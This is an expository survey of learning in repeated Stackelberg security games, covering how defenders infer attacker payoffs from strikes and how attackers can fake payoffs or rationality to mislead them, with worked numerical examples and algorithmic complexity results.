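A defender who faces the same attacker many times can start without a prior over the attacker's payoffs or a range for them. It tries a coverage, sees which target the attacker strikes, and tries another. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, argue that the defender then needs no initial estimates and ends up with a coverage fitted to its actual attacker instead of a compromise between possible ones. They concede that the approach is questionable against terrorists, but think it reasonable for routine operations against, for example, smugglers.

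Suppose the defender knows only its own payoffs, and the attacker sees each coverage and strikes the target that is then best for it.

### Regions of coverage

For each target t, the coverages at which striking t is the attacker's best response form a region. The best-response constraints in the defender's linear program for t define this region. Because they are linear, the region is convex and has flat boundaries. These constraints are the only part of the program that contains the attacker's payoffs, so a defender who has located the boundaries of every region can solve the programs without knowing those payoffs.

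In the game with one guard and targets A and B, c_A alone determines the coverage. The attacker strikes A when c_A is below 3/4 and B when it is above 3/4. A defender who doesn't know this boundary can find it by binary search. It first tries c_A = 1/2 and sees a strike on A, so the boundary is at 1/2 or above. It next tries 3/4, where the attacker is indifferent and strikes A under the tie rule. At 7/8 the attacker strikes B, so the boundary lies between 3/4 and 7/8. Each trial halves the interval, so after ten trials the defender knows the boundary to within 1/1024.

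If the attacker gains nothing from a guarded target, a boundary at 3/4 means that the attacker gains three times as much from an unguarded A as from an unguarded B. The best coverage would be the same whether the gains were 3 and 1 or 300 and 100.

During the search, the defender's expected loss is 1/2 in the first trial and 1/4 in the second. In each of the other eight, the guard is at A slightly too often, so the attacker strikes B and the defender's expected loss is between 3/4 and 7/8. The total is about 7, compared with 5 for ten rounds of the maximin coverage and 2.5 for a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs. After the search, the defender loses about 1/4 less per round than with maximin coverage, so it makes up the extra loss in eight rounds. A defender who expects only a few more attacks should search less precisely.

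### Searching among many targets

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, gave the first general algorithm for this problem. It applies to any Stackelberg game in which the leader has m pure strategies and the follower n responses. With more than two responses, a binary search between two known regions can run into a third. The algorithm therefore keeps an overestimate of each region, which at first includes every mixed strategy, and shrinks these overestimates until they no longer overlap:

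1. The leader tries random mixed strategies until it has a point in every region.
2. It picks two overestimates that overlap and tries a point in the overlap. The response there can match at most one of the two regions, so the leader runs a binary search from this point towards a known point in a region that it does not match. This gives a point on a new boundary.
3. Further binary searches close to that point give enough points to fix the whole boundary, and the leader trims the overestimates.

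If L is the number of bits of precision required, each binary search takes O(L) trials and finding each boundary takes O(mL) trials. There are at most n(n − 1)/2 boundaries, so finding them all takes O(mn²L) trials. The random search in the first step adds O((1/v) n log n) trials, where v is the smallest region's share of the space.

Both terms can be very large in a security game, because v can be tiny and m, the number of pure strategies, is the number of possible guard postings. With five guards and twenty targets, m was 15,504.

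Blum and colleagues avoid the first problem by searching among coverages, each of which has only n numbers. They use Tauman Kalai and Vempala's method for maximising a linear function over a convex region when one can only test whether a given point is in the region. The attacker's response provides this test, since a coverage is in target t's region exactly when the attacker strikes t.

The method needs a starting point well inside each region, and random sampling might never find one. Blum and colleagues have the defender optimise as if only the targets struck so far existed, leaving almost no coverage on the rest. If the attacker then strikes a new target, the defender has a point in a new region and starts again with a longer list. If the attacker strikes a target already on the list, the best coverage overall also lies in a known region. The unlisted targets were already as tempting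 as they could be, so to redirect the attacker to one of them, the defender would have to guard the attacker's current favourites more heavily. But if the defender had enough guards to do that, it could already have used them to get a higher payoff.

The defender restarts at most n − 1 times and each time solves up to n problems, at a cost of roughly n^4.5 trials each. To come within ε of the best payoff with probability 1 − δ, it needs

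O(n^6.5 (log(n/(εδ)) + L))

trials. The proof assumes that every region that is not empty contains a ball of radius 1/2^L. Some such condition is necessary. If the attacker strikes the one harmless target only at a single exact coverage, the defender has no way to home in on it.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number of trials to O(n³L). Its method returns to mapping boundaries in the space of coverages. There are at most about n² boundaries, and each takes O(nL) trials to map. A new step uses a single trial to check whether any undiscovered target has a region hidden inside the overestimate of target i's region. The defender takes the coverage in that overestimate that guards i most heavily and removes all protection from the undiscovered targets. No other coverage in the overestimate makes i less attractive or the undiscovered targets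 more attractive, so if the attacker still strikes i, no undiscovered target can have a region there.

This step assumes that a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it. Blum and colleagues assume the same.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that takes only about n trials, apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the fewest possible. The paper proves that all the regions share one optimal coverage once the defender drops any coverage that makes no difference, so the defender can run one search instead of n. In the two-target game, for example, the programs for A and B both gave (3/4, 1/4).

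Each strike narrows the search for the optimal coverage, which holds the attacker's best payoff as low as the guards can make it. If the attacker strikes target i, it expects at least that payoff there, so the optimal coverage must guard i at least as heavily as the coverage just tried. The Clinch algorithm uses a cutting-plane method, which repeatedly removes part of the space that cannot contain the solution.

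For twenty targets, n^6.5 is about 286 million, n³ is 8,000 and n is 20. The number of trials also depends on constants and on the precision, which the papers define slightly differently. Since each trial requires an attack, only the last method looks usable against an attacker who strikes a few times a month.

### Exponential search in general games

Peng and colleagues prove that outside security games, any algorithm needs a number of trials exponential in m, the number of leader actions, in the worst case. In their example, the leader earns 1 from every ordinary response and far more from one special response. The follower gives the special response only if the leader spreads its probability almost evenly over one specific half of its actions. The leader doesn't know which half, and trying a wrong one rules out only that one, out of 184,756 possible halves when there are 20 actions.

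In a security game, a response cannot stay hidden in this way. A target's appeal to the attacker depends only on its own coverage, so the defender knows that the attacker is most likely to strike an undiscovered target when that target is unguarded.

For general games, Peng and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient if either m or n is fixed. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found several faults in this algorithm. It lets the leader decide how the follower breaks ties. It can fail even when all its assumptions hold, because a binary search may run along a line that never leaves one region. It also picks random points with no limit on their number of digits, and such a point can lie so close to a boundary that the binary search takes a number of trials exponential in L.

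Their corrected algorithm draws its random points from a finite grid and tests points slightly inside a region instead of its corners, where ties occur. With probability 1 − ζ it finds an optimal commitment in about

n² (m⁷ L log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m))

trials, apart from logarithmic factors, where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. A finer grid makes failure less likely but lengthens the binary searches.

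### Attackers who change from round to round

A port faces different smugglers on different days. If the attacker's type changes, the defender may never be able to stop learning, so researchers measure its regret. Regret is the total payoff the best fixed coverage would have earned against the same sequence of attackers, minus the defender's actual total. With a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

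In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) let an adversary choose the sequence of attackers in advance from k types whose payoffs the defender knows. Standard learning algorithms choose from a finite list of actions, but there are infinitely many possible coverages, and the defender's payoff jumps wherever an attacker switches targets. Balcan and colleagues overlay the regions of all the types, dividing the coverages into cells where no type changes its response. The defender's payoff is linear within each cell, so the defender need only consider the corners, or points very near them if an attacker would break a tie against the defender.

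Suppose one type of attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B, and another gains 1 at A and 3 at B. The first type's boundary is at c_A = 3/4 and the second's is at c_A = 1/4, so the defender has four candidates for c_A: 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. Each round, the defender draws a candidate with probability proportional to its weight, then lowers the weights of candidates that did badly or would have done badly. If 80% of the attackers are of the first type, almost all the weight moves to 3/4. The defender's average payoff approaches −0.35, which a defender with the correct prior gets from the start.

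To update all four weights, the defender has to know which type it faced. When c_A is between 1/4 and 3/4, it can tell from the target, because each type strikes a different one. At c_A = 0.9, both types strike B. A defender who sees only the target must therefore spend some rounds exploring, and its regret bound is higher. Balcan and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible types is large enough compared with T, regret must grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round does not approach zero.

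The random draw matters because an adversary can exploit a predictable defender. If the defender is sure to choose 3/4, the adversary sends the second type, and if it is sure to choose 1/4, the adversary sends the first. The defender then loses 3/4 every time, although a constant coverage of 1/2 would lose only 1/2. In *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Chen, Ji and Han (2026) instead randomise by adding noise to the record of past attackers. They then use DOBSS, the solver behind the LAX schedules, to find the best coverage against the noisy record.

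*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) removes the strong assumption that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible follower type. In its model, the follower's type is drawn independently at random in each round, and the leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor their frequencies.

If the leader sees only the response, regret can be exponential in L, even with a small, fixed number of actions and types. The proof uses about 2^(2L) games, each with a different tiny region where the leader earns anything. Outside that region, the leader sees the same mixture of responses in every game, so it has to try the regions one by one. With 32-bit payoffs (L = 32), the regret is on the order of 2^64.

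When the leader also learns each follower's type, as police might after an arrest, the algorithm by Bollini and colleagues works in stages, each with half the tolerance of the one before. At each stage, the leader estimates how common the types are and sets aside any too rare to matter at that tolerance. It then maps the regions of the remaining types and keeps only the commitments that could still be close to optimal. By the time the leader needs many trials for precision, all the commitments it tries are nearly optimal. The regret grows roughly as √T, though it can still be exponential in the number of leader actions.

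In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to known payoffs but allow attackers to strike several targets at once. A poacher may set many snares, and a hacker who controls more machines can disable more servers. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes can all change from round to round, even adversarially.

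A defender in this model can do well even if it sees only its total payoff for the round. Suppose an unknown mix of the two types attacks targets A and B, with each attacker striking one target. The defender loses 1/4 to an attacker of either type at one of the coverages (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), and 3/4 at the other. At (1, 0), every attacker strikes B and the defender loses 1 to each. Whatever the mix, the payoff at (1, 0) is the sum of the payoffs at the other two coverages, so the defender can estimate it without trying (1, 0). Chen, Zhang and colleagues choose a small set of basis coverages from which the defender can work out the payoffs of all the candidates in this way.

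| Result | What the defender knows beforehand | What it sees after each round | Regret, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues | Payoffs of k types | Type | √(T n² k log(nk)) |
| Balcan and colleagues | Payoffs of k types | Target struck | T^(2/3) n k log^(1/3)(nk) |
| Bollini and colleagues | Neither payoffs nor frequencies of types | Response and type | √T, with logarithmic factors |
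| Bollini and colleagues | Neither payoffs nor frequencies of types | Response | Can be exponential in L |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Payoffs of every type | Types and numbers of targets struck | √T |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Payoffs of every type | Total payoff | √T |

The last two rows leave out factors that depend on the size of the game. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than √T in their model. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, or 0.01 a round, while T^(2/3) is about 464, or 0.046 a round.

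### Paying for information before play

A defender can also investigate before the game begins. In *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games*, Palafox, Milzman and colleagues (2025) study a player with a prior over several "worlds", each with its own payoffs, and a fixed budget of scouts to divide among them. If world i is the true one, the scouts assigned to it report it with probability r_i, and otherwise the player hears nothing. The r_i add up to 1. The opponent knows how the player divided its scouts and what they reported.

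We can treat the two attacker types as worlds. If they are equally likely, a defender who doesn't know the type gets −1/2 and one who does gets −1/4. If the defender divides its scouts evenly between the types, it learns the type half the time and otherwise still considers the types equally likely, so it averages −3/8. If it assigns all its scouts to the first type, it also gets a report half the time, but otherwise it can infer that the attacker is of the second type, so it always knows the type and gets −1/4.

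Larger games need a numerical method. Palafox and colleagues start with a guess for the r_i, find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, and calculate how small changes in the r_i would affect the player's expected cost. They then move the r_i in the direction that lowers the cost and repeat. This finds a local optimum, which may not be the best overall.

The researchers tested the model on a tower that an attacker can approach from three directions. The attacker's forces count triple in its preferred direction and double in the others, and the defender thinks each direction is equally likely to be the preferred one. The best plan was again to put all the scouts in one direction and learn for certain whether the attacker preferred it. But the gain was small, because the defender's expected loss hardly depended on where the scouts went. When the researchers made one direction more dangerous,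 a defender without any scouting information placed more of its forces there, even if the attacker was unlikely to prefer that direction.

With scouts, the defender can learn without suffering attacks as trials. But it has to know the possible worlds, the payoffs in each and a prior over them, much as in the LAX model.

### Truthful and short-sighted attackers

All the results based on responses assume that the attacker answers truthfully and does not look ahead, so that each strike shows what it prefers at the current coverage. Letchford and colleagues justify this by supposing either that a new attacker arrives every round or that the same attacker cares only about the present. A smuggler who expects to return might strike a second-best target today to mislead the defender. An attacker that is a learning algorithm may respond to the average of all past coverages instead of the current one.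 Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) note in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* that testing a coverage far from that average can then take many rounds.

Haghtalab and colleagues weaken the assumption by having the defender react slowly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, with γ below 1. If the defender waits D rounds before acting on a response, a false answer can gain the attacker at most γ^D/(1 − γ) later, so the attacker will never give up more than that in the current round. Its answers are then nearly truthful, and Clinch tolerates the small errors that remain. To keep the bound below 0.01, the defender has to wait 66 rounds if γ is 0.9, and 917 rounds if γ is 0.99.

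## An attacker that fakes its payoffs

Reacting slowly protects a defender only against an impatient attacker. An attacker that expects to strike for years can give up some early gains to mislead the defender while the defender is learning. The simplest way is to choose a false set of payoffs and respond to every coverage as an attacker with those payoffs would, which researchers call imitative deception. Because the responses are consistent, the defender cannot tell this attacker from one that really has those payoffs.

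When the attacker knows the whole game and the defender knows only its own payoffs, most models leave out the individual trials. The attacker reports a type, true or false, and the defender plays its best commitment against that type.

### How far to lie

In the game with one guard and targets A and B, the attacker gains 3 from an unguarded A and 1 from an unguarded B. If it acts as though it gained r from an unguarded A, the defender learns to guard A with probability r/(1 + r) and B with probability 1/(1 + r). This coverage makes the two targets equally attractive to an attacker that really has the faked payoffs, so the tie rule determines which target the attacker strikes.

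| Claimed gain at A | Learned coverage (A, B) | Strike falls on | Attacker's true payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | (3/4, 1/4) | A | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 | (2/3, 1/3) | A | 1 | −1/3 |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | A | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/2 | (1/3, 2/3) | B | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The attacker plays down its interest in A to draw the guard away from it. It does best by claiming a gain of 1, which doubles both its own payoff and the defender's loss. If it claims less, the defender prefers a strike on B and steers the attacker there, which leaves the attacker worse off than if it had been honest.

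At a claimed gain of 1, the defender ends up with its maximin coverage, which it could have computed without observing a single attack.

### Why the best lie leads to maximin

Gan and colleagues prove that in every game of the standard form, whatever the attacker's true payoffs, some optimal lie leads the defender to play a maximin strategy. Nguyen and Xu give a different proof of the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*.

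The proof first limits what any lie can achieve. Let ū be the defender's maximin payoff. The coverage the defender learns must promise it at least ū, since otherwise it would play the maximin coverage instead. The attacker keeps up its act, so the strike falls where the defender expects and the defender really does get at least ū. If the strike falls on target t, the coverage of t must therefore be at least

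z_t = max(0, (ū − p_t)/(r_t − p_t))

where r_t and p_t are the defender's payoffs at t with and without a guard. Extra coverage always hurts the attacker, so no lie can earn it more than its best true payoff against the coverage z.

The second half of the proof shows that the attacker can reach this limit. The defender has enough guards for z, because the maximin coverage protects every target at least as much as z does. z is also a maximin strategy, because a strike on any target leaves the defender with at least ū. If the attacker claims payoffs exactly opposite to the defender's, the game appears to be zero-sum. The defender's best commitment in a zero-sum game is a maximin strategy, so it plays z. Every target with some coverage is then equally good for the imitated type, so the attacker can strike its true favourite among them without revealing the deception.

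This lie needs an adjustment if the attacker's favourite is a target that the maximin strategy leaves unguarded. Nguyen and Xu give an example with one guard and three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarded | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, unguarded | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker, guarded | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Attacker, unguarded | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3, the attacker strikes target 3, and both players get 1/3. If the attacker instead claims payoffs opposite to the defender's, making the game zero-sum, the defender uses its maximin coverage of (2/3, 1/3, 0). The attacker would like to strike the unguarded target 3 for a payoff of 1. But an attacker with the claimed payoffs would gain nothing there and would strike target 1 or 2, where the liar's true payoff is at most 1/3. This lie is therefore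 no better than the truth. The attacker has to claim a gain of 1/3 at target 3, just enough to make a strike there believable. It then gets 1 and the defender gets 0.

Gan and colleagues give a condition that rules out this case. If the maximin coverage of every target is strictly between 0 and 1, pretending that the game is zero-sum is an optimal lie, and every optimal lie leads to the maximin coverage. They consider the condition mild because defenders seldom leave a target completely unprotected or have enough guards to protect one fully. Nguyen and Xu state that the zero-sum lie is optimal whenever the attacker can tell it, but their own example shows that the coverage condition is necessary.

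The attacker's lie that the game is zero-sum is also plausible, since a defender may well expect its enemy to want the opposite of what the defender wants. If the game really is zero-sum, the attacker has nothing to gain from lying.

### Limited lies and other games

A defender may know enough about the attacker to rule out some lies. Nguyen and Xu compute the best lie when the attacker can misstate its payoffs only within given intervals, or only at a given number of targets. For each target, they assume the attacker will strike it and solve mixed-integer programs to find the lie that minimizes the defender's coverage there.

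The experiments used random games with rewards between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1, averaging results over 250 games for each setting. Increasing the interval width from 1 to 2 raised both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. The attacker also gained more when it could lie about more targets, but each additional target helped less. Solving time grew exponentially with the number of targets, though games with 160 targets still took less than eight minutes.

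The maximin theorem does not extend to all Stackelberg games, because it relies on the attacker always gaining, and the defender always losing, when guards move away from the target being attacked. Nguyen and Xu give the counterexample of a couple choosing between opera and basketball. If both go to the opera, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If both go to basketball, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. With an honest follower, the leader chooses the opera and the follower gets 1. If the follower pretends the game is zero-sum, the leader plays its maximin strategy, choosing basketball with probability 2/3, and the follower gets 4/3. The follower does even better by pretending it will go to basketball whatever the leader does, because the leader then chooses basketball too and the follower gets 2.

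*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) settles the general case. It proves that a follower can bring about an outcome if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. To find its best lie, the follower solves a linear program for each of its possible responses, finding the leader strategy that maximises the follower's true payoff while giving the leader at least the maximin payoff. It then constructs false payoffs that produce the best of these outcomes. The whole procedure takes polynomial time. If the leader would have several equally good commitments under the false payoffs, the follower can adjust those payoffs so that only one is optimal, losing only an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff.

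Lying can multiply the follower's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. In one of their examples, the leader earns 1 if both players choose their first action and 0 otherwise. The follower's first action pays it 1 if the leader chooses its second action and 0 otherwise, while the follower's second action always pays it α. To keep an honest follower on its first action, the leader can choose its own first action with probability at most 1 − α. If α is 0.01, the leader gets 0.99 and the follower 0.01. If the follower pretends α is 0.99, the leader gets 0.01 and the follower 0.99.

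### Committing to a policy

The lie succeeds because the defender always plays the best commitment against whatever type it has learned. Gan and colleagues instead have the defender commit to a policy, which assigns to each reported type a coverage and one of that type's best responses to that coverage. The attacker knows the policy and chooses its report accordingly.

In the two-target game, suppose the defender responds to a claim of equal gains with the coverage (1/2, 49/100). The imitated type strictly prefers B, so the liar must also strike B. It earns 0.51, less than the 3/4 it would get by being honest.

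The defender has to fit its policy to each report rather than take 1/100 off B's coverage every time. With that fixed cut, even an honest attacker would strike B. Worse, an attacker could claim a gain of 99 at A. The defender would then learn (0.99, 0.01), play (0.99, 0), and lose 1 in every round to a strike on B.

Gan and colleagues measure a policy by its efficiency. For each attacker type, they take the ratio of the defender's payoff under the policy to what it would have received if the attacker had been truthful. The efficiency is the lowest such ratio over all types. They don't use the defender's worst-case payoff because no policy can improve on believing every report by that measure. An attacker whose true payoffs are opposite to the defender's limits the defender to its maximin payoff under any policy, and a defender who believes every report already gets that much.

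For the ratio to make sense, the paper first shifts the payoffs so that none is negative. In the two-target game, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs turns −1/4 into 3/4 and −1/2 into 1/2, so a defender who believes every report has an efficiency of 2/3. This figure depends on the size of the shift. Adding 10 instead would give an efficiency of 0.97 for the same loss.

When the list of possible types is finite, the following algorithm determines whether any policy has an efficiency of at least ξ:

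1. Compute the defender's Stackelberg value against each type, and sort the types from the highest value to the lowest.
2. For each type in turn, find the minimum coverage h_i that target i needs if this report is to lead to a strike on i. It must give the defender at least ξ times its Stackelberg value against this type, and it must be high enough that no earlier type would gain by making this report.
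3. Let the type choose its favourite target when every target i has coverage h_i. That is the target it will strike. Give each target the lower of h_i and its coverage in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium against this type.
4. Check whether the resulting policy has an efficiency of at least ξ. If it doesn't, no policy does.

A binary search over ξ then finds the best policy. The order of the types matters because a later type that imitates an earlier one does little harm to the defender, who still gets at least ξ times the earlier type's value, and that value is no lower than the later type's. Under the resulting policy, every type does best by reporting truthfully.

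Suppose the only types in the two-target game are the one that gains 3 at A and an even-handed one that gains 1 at either target. The defender's values against them, after adding 1, are 3/4 and 1/2. Take ξ = 1. For the first type, both minimum coverages are 3/4, so it chooses A, and the policy gives it the usual (3/4, 1/4). For the even-handed type, B needs only 1/2, but A needs 3/4 to keep the first type from lying, so the even-handed type chooses B, and the policy gives it (1/2, 1/2) with a strike on B. The first type would gain only 1/2 by imitating the even-handed one. The policy has an efficiency of 1, so the attacker's ability to lie does not reduce the defender's payoff.

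This policy works so well because there is a gap between the two types. An attacker that plans to strike A will make whichever report leaves A least guarded, and likewise for B, so only the lowest coverage the policy offers at each target matters. With two types, these were 3/4 at A and 1/2 at B, more than one guard can provide at the same time. If the attacker's gain at A can instead be anything from 1 to 3, reports that lead to an attack on A and reports that lead to an attack on B come arbitrarily close together, which is possible only if the two lowest coverages add up to at most 1. The defender can then do equally well with a single coverage that ignores the report. The most efficient one is about (0.57, 0.43), with an efficiency of 0.76. Against the attacker that gains 3 at A, it gives the defender −0.43, only slightly better than the −1/2 the defender gets by believing the lie.

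### Policies with a prior, and random outcomes

A defender with a prior over attacker types can look for the policy with the highest average payoff. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues give the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher whose payoffs depend on black-market prices, which are equally likely to be at either of two levels. At one level, the poacher gains 3 from area 1 and 1/3 from area 2. At the other, it gains 1 from either area. It loses 1 if caught. The ranger earns 1 for a catch in area 1 and 0.99 for one in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher gets away.

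An honest poacher of the first type faces the coverage (3/4, 1/4) and gets 0, while the ranger gets 1/2. By imitating the second type, the poacher changes the coverage to (1/2, 1/2), gets 1, and reduces the ranger's payoff to 0. The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 slightly more often after a report of the second type, so that poachers of that type strike area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against the second type from 0 to −0.005, but a liar would now lose 1/3 on average. The ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers were always truthful and 0 under the best single coverage.

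In general Stackelberg games, such policies are hard to find. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that, with k types, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best payoff unless P = NP. The algorithm based on efficiency is fast only because security games have a simpler structure.

Randomising makes the general problem easier to solve. If the leader draws an outcome at random after each report and considers only policies that give the follower no reason to lie, a linear program finds the best policy. Randomising can also raise the leader's payoff. In an example with two targets and three equally likely attacker types, two of the types are tempted to imitate the third. Any policy with a fixed outcome for each report either leaves one of the two with a reason to imitate the third or has to give that type a better outcome for being honest. If a report of the third type instead leads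 to a strike on either target with equal probability, neither of the other two can count on reaching its favourite target by lying. The defender's average payoff rises from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

Gan and colleagues use a similar idea in a heuristic for security games where the defender has no list of types. The defender plays its usual best commitment c against the reported type, but uses tiny shifts in coverage to steer the strike at random among the targets that are tied for that type. It selects target i with probability proportional to

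exp(φ u_d(c, i))

This rule, called quantal response, is the one that the error-prone attackers in *Beyond Best Response* followed, with φ in place of λ and the defender's payoffs in place of the attacker's. It doesn't hurt an honest attacker, because the tied targets are worth the same to it, but it does hurt a liar. In the two-target game, a liar that claims equal gains has to strike A and B equally often, so it averages 1 instead of 3/2. That is still more than the 3/4 it gets by being honest, so in this game the heuristic reduces the incentive to lie without removing it.

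Gan and colleagues generated random games, typically with 100 attacker types, 50 targets and 10 guards, and averaged the results of at least 50 games for each setting. When all the types were random, a defender who believed every report lost very little. When the list also included a type with payoffs opposite to the defender's, believing every report became far less efficient, as the theorem implies. The optimal policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss, and the heuristic usually performed somewhere between the two. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, the optimal policy took about eight minutes to compute and the heuristic took 0.2 seconds, not counting the time to find the equilibria.

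Gan, Xu and colleagues ran similar tests on general Stackelberg games with a prior. Their policies gave the leader nearly as much as it would get from truthful followers, and clearly more than the best single commitment. In some of these games, a leader that believed every report did better against lying followers than against truthful ones.

### Faking mistakes

An attacker can also hide how rational it is. In Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs but uses past strikes to estimate λ, the quantal-response parameter that measures how reliably the attacker picks its best target. In their example, one guard protects two targets:

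| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | Strike on target 1 | Strike on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard at target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against a rational attacker, the guard always stays at target 1. The attacker strikes there anyway, so the defender gets 10 and the attacker 1. If the attacker instead strikes at random, the defender concludes that λ is zero and moves the guard to target 2 to avoid the loss of 100. The attacker then averages 4.5 and the defender −9.5.

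The remedy is again a policy, this time one that maps estimates of λ to coverages. The defender picks the estimate that it wants the attacker to produce and responds to every other estimate with the coverage that hurts the attacker most. In the example, the defender can keep the guard at target 1 whatever it sees. Striking at random then earns the attacker only 1/2, so the attacker returns to rational play. But if the attacker really strikes at random, the defender loses 45 per round on average under this policy, when it could have lost only 9.5. The policy is therefore safe only if the defender is confident that apparent mistakes are deliberate.

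In random games with up to 100 targets, attackers facing an unsuspecting defender imitated a low λ, and did so less as the game came closer to zero-sum. Against a defender using the policy, they chose values close to 10, the highest the experiment allowed.

### What the attacker must know, do and pay

Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker always acts as if its fake payoffs were real. With the best unrestricted lie, the attacker loses nothing by doing so once the defender has finished learning, because the target it strikes is also the best one under its true payoffs, given the coverage it faces. The assumption matters more for the defender's policy. When the defender plays (1/2, 49/100), a lying attacker is supposed to strike B and gain 0.51, but it could gain 3/2 by striking A. Striking A would expose the lie, and the defender could then return to (3/4, 1/4), but the policy does not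 prevent the first such strike.

In other games, having to act consistently with the lie can lower the follower's payoff even when the lie succeeds. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation. The leader then commits to cooperating, and both players get −1 instead of the −2 they would get if both defected, so deception can help the leader too. But the follower has to cooperate as well, although it could get 0 by defecting.

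The attacker also has to know the defender's payoffs to work out the maximin coverage. In the two-target game, the best lie is to claim a gain of 1 at A, but the attacker's payoff drops sharply if it claims slightly less. If it claims 0.95, the defender steers the strike to B and the attacker gets 0.49, less than if it had been honest. A cautious liar would claim a little more than 1, since a claim of 1.1 still earns it 1.43. But if the attacker is wrong about the defender's losses, it doesn't know where the drop occurs. If the defender actually loses 2 at A and 1 at B, a claim of 1 leads to a strike on B and the attacker gets only 1/2.

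Finally, the models leave out what the attacker loses by lying while the defender learns. In the ten-trial binary search from the previous case, for example, an honest attacker earns about 8.5 in total. One that imitates equal gains earns about 6.5, because it has to strike B whenever A's coverage is above 1/2, even when striking A would earn it more. After the search, it gains an extra 3/4 in every round, so it recovers the loss in three rounds. A patient attacker would accept that loss, but smugglers who act independently might not, since each would bear the whole loss from their own false answer while the others shared the benefit.

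Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, include these costs. In their game, the defender has a prior over the attacker's types and updates its belief after each strike. The game lasts only two or three rounds, and both players move simultaneously in each. The researchers compute an equilibrium in which both sides plan ahead, and count an attacker as lying when it strikes a target that isn't its best immediate choice.

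In two-round games with two types, attackers lied in the first round most often when the defender's prior was not close to 0 or 1, since a defender who is almost certain of the attacker's type is hard to mislead. Attackers lied more when there were more targets and less when there were nearly enough guards for every target. In three-round games, they lied somewhat more in the first round because they had two later rounds to benefit from the lie.

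Nguyen, Wang and colleagues also compared defenders in 220 three-round games with five targets. A defender that assumed every strike reflected the attacker's true payoffs lost heavily to a deceptive attacker. Allowing for deception avoided most of this loss, even though the defender still used the strikes to update its belief.

One result concerns repeated games in which the defender commits to a coverage each round and the attacker sees it before striking. With two targets, two types and one guard, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies, even though it cares about later rounds. The result assumes that rewards are positive, penalties are negative, and the defender does not choose its commitments at random. Whether it extends to more targets and types remains open.

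## A defender who alone knows what is vulnerable

A defender often knows which of its buildings is poorly built or how many officers are on duty, while the attacker has only a prior about these facts. If the attacker strikes just once, the defender learns nothing useful from watching it, but has to decide before the attack how much to disclose.

### Why protecting a weak site can backfire

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a defender who spends money on protection before an attacker chooses where to strike. As *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) summarises it, there are two sites, and only the defender knows how vulnerable the first one is. Spending more on a vulnerable site makes an attack there less likely to succeed, but the attacker sees the spending and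 may infer from it that the site is vulnerable.

Suppose the defender spends a share x of its budget on site A and the rest on site B. It loses 1 if an attack succeeds, and the attacker gains 1. An attack on B succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.3x. Site A is equally likely to be weak or strong. An attack on A succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.2x if A is weak and 0.4 − 0.4x if it is strong, so spending on A reduces the risk less when A is weak.

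If the defender splits its budget evenly whether or not A is weak, an attack on A succeeds with probability 0.7 when A is weak and 0.2 when it is not, for an average of 0.45. An attack on B also succeeds with probability 0.45, so the attacker is indifferent between the two sites. If it strikes each site half the time, the defender's average loss when A is weak is 0.575. Raising A's share of the budget to 3/4 would cut the chance of a successful attack there from 0.7 to 0.65. But if the attacker takes the extra spending as a sign of weakness, it is sure to strike A, and the defender's loss rises to 0.65.

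The defender could instead choose the best split for each state and accept that the attacker will work out which state it is. It then spends its whole budget on A when A is weak and a seventh of it on A when A is strong. Its losses are 0.6 and 0.34, both higher than with the even split.

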